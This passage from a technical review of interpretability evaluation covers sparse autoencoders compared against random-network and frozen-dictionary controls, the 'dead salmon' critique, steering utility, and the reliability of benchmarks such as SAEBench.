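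This is probably because text already has sparse, readable structure, and a random network preserves some of it. Latents from random networks responded mostly to one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Among the smallest models, random networks also scored clearly lower than trained ones.

SAEs on trained networks may therefore still find learned concepts, but a high average fuzzing score can't establish that they do. Tests for particular concepts can provide better evidence. In the chess experiments, for example, SAEs recovered the board much better from the trained network than from an untrained one. Loss recovered doesn't help here, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

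### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in four ways: normally, with fixed random decoder directions, with fixed random encoder directions, and with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

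The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs, and their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, they matched or beat normal SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, a soft-frozen decoder is far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can set freely. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

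The fully frozen versions are a stricter control, and most metrics distinguished them from normal SAEs. The frozen versions explained only 58% to 60% of the variance. On RAVEL, where doing nothing scores 0.5, a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and a normal SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7.

The exception was probing, where a single latent from an SAE with a frozen decoder identified concepts as accurately as one from a normal SAE, at 0.70. This makes sense because the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, could still learn. Even with a frozen encoder, accuracy was 0.65, probably because some of the 73,728 random detectors will match a concept by chance. Good probing results from a large dictionary are therefore weak evidence that its directions are ones the model uses.

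### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis involved many statistical tests, with no correction for their number. If there are no real effects, about 50 of 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold will still give statistically significant results by chance.

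*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is harder to correct for, because a random network's activations still carry information about the words, and a probe can learn from that even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

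The paper's remedy is to run the entire analysis on randomised copies of the network and require the real one to do better. With 20 copies, the probability that the real network beats them all by chance is 1/21, just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained checkpoint. None of these controls requires retraining a large model.

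Beating a random network is only a first step, because several incompatible explanations may all beat it. The paper also exempts exploratory work, so an SAE doesn't need to pass if researchers use it only to suggest hypotheses that they then test separately.

### Controls for the alternatives

Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or crosscoders. Some other methods have been tested with narrower controls. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling fitted shuffled labels badly, as it should, and activation oracles did better than an untrained copy. Distributed alignment search passed its control on small untrained networks but failed on wide ones. The Goodfire study of neuron modes included random directions as a baseline, but the human audit of ICA did not. Natural-language autoencoders failed a related test, because implausible descriptions gave almost equally good reconstructions.

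Each control tests a different claim. For example, shuffling the labels shows that a method can't fit an arbitrary arrangement, but not that the network had to learn the arrangement the method found. Testing transcoders on a random network would be especially useful because their main advantage over SAEs is in description scores.

### Whether readable features are more useful

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAEs with better description scores are also better for steering. It covers 90 SAEs for three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For every pair of SAEs, the study checks whether the one with the better description score also steers better, and computes roughly

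τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, where τ was 0.54. SAEs with about 520 or 820 active latents showed no clear correlation. When the researchers steered only with latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token, τ fell to about zero.

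Description scores are therefore a poor guide to which SAE will steer well. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a clear latent steers better than an unclear one from the same SAE. Steering is also only one use of SAEs, and someone looking for hypotheses needs readable features even if they steer badly.

### Alternatives and SAEs on the same model

The table below includes only comparisons in which the alternative and the SAE used the same model and data. In each cell, the alternative's figure comes first and the SAE's second.

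| Alternative | Model | Reconstruction | Model's predictions | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Pythia 160M | | Loss rises 1.46%, 0.79% | Fuzzing 83.7%, 71.8% |
| Skip transcoder | Pythia 160M | | Loss rises 0.59%, 0.79% | Fuzzing 86.9%, 71.8% |
| ScopeSAE | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Error 0.24, 0.13 | Divergence 495, 109 | Rating 4.44, 4.15 |
| Crosscoder | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | | | Rating 4.16, 4.15 |
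| Largest hidden entries | Disease model | Variance 19.1%, 99.8% | | Rule score 0.751, 0.699 |
| Learned dictionary | Disease model | Variance 92.5%, 99.8% | | Rule score 0.300, 0.699 |

The Pythia figures, from Paulo and colleagues, are for 64 active latents. The disease model, from *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), is a transformer that processes patients' medical histories. The rule score measures how well simple rules predict when a feature is active, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. ICA and natural-language autoencoders are missing because their comparisons with SAEs used other tests, such as probing and audits.

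Three of the alternatives were more readable than the SAE but less faithful. The clearest case is the disease model, where keeping only the hidden entries above a threshold gave the best rule score but lost about four fifths of the variance. A method can apparently become more readable by leaving out what is hard to read, so a readability score is of little use without a measure of what the method discarded.

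Of the methods compared, only the skip transcoder was both more faithful and more interpretable than the SAE. Part of its advantage comes from its added matrix, which remains unexplained. An ordinary transcoder was more interpretable than the SAE but raised the loss almost twice as much.

### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

The same result can look different depending on the formula. In the earlier example, a rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.8 gave a loss recovered of 96%, but it is also a 12% increase in loss. If researchers set the activation to its average instead of zero, and the resulting loss was 5 instead of 10, the loss recovered would be 88%. Whether a high or low score is better can also vary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures completeness by how far the model's output moves when the circuit is removed, so a high value is good, whereas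 Arora and colleagues want a low one.

Faithfulness scores depend partly on where a method is applied. Replacing an MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, while replacing the whole residual stream affects everything passed on by earlier layers. Readability scores depend on the judge, the passages and the score expected from guessing. For example, 65% accuracy is good on an intruder test but poor on detection.

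Small differences may be noise even within one study. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 on description scores, or 0.035 on probing with one latent. The tests' rankings of very different SAEs correlated moderately, at 0.44 on average, but the average correlation was 0.08 for SAEs that differed in only one setting.

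Scores on two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell as SAEs trained for longer, at least when the tests deleted 500 latents. An untrained SAE could therefore score higher than a trained one. Liu and Han relied partly on targeted probe perturbation to argue for ICA. Their probing results and human audit don't depend on it, but their claim that ICA is better for selective editing needs a better test.
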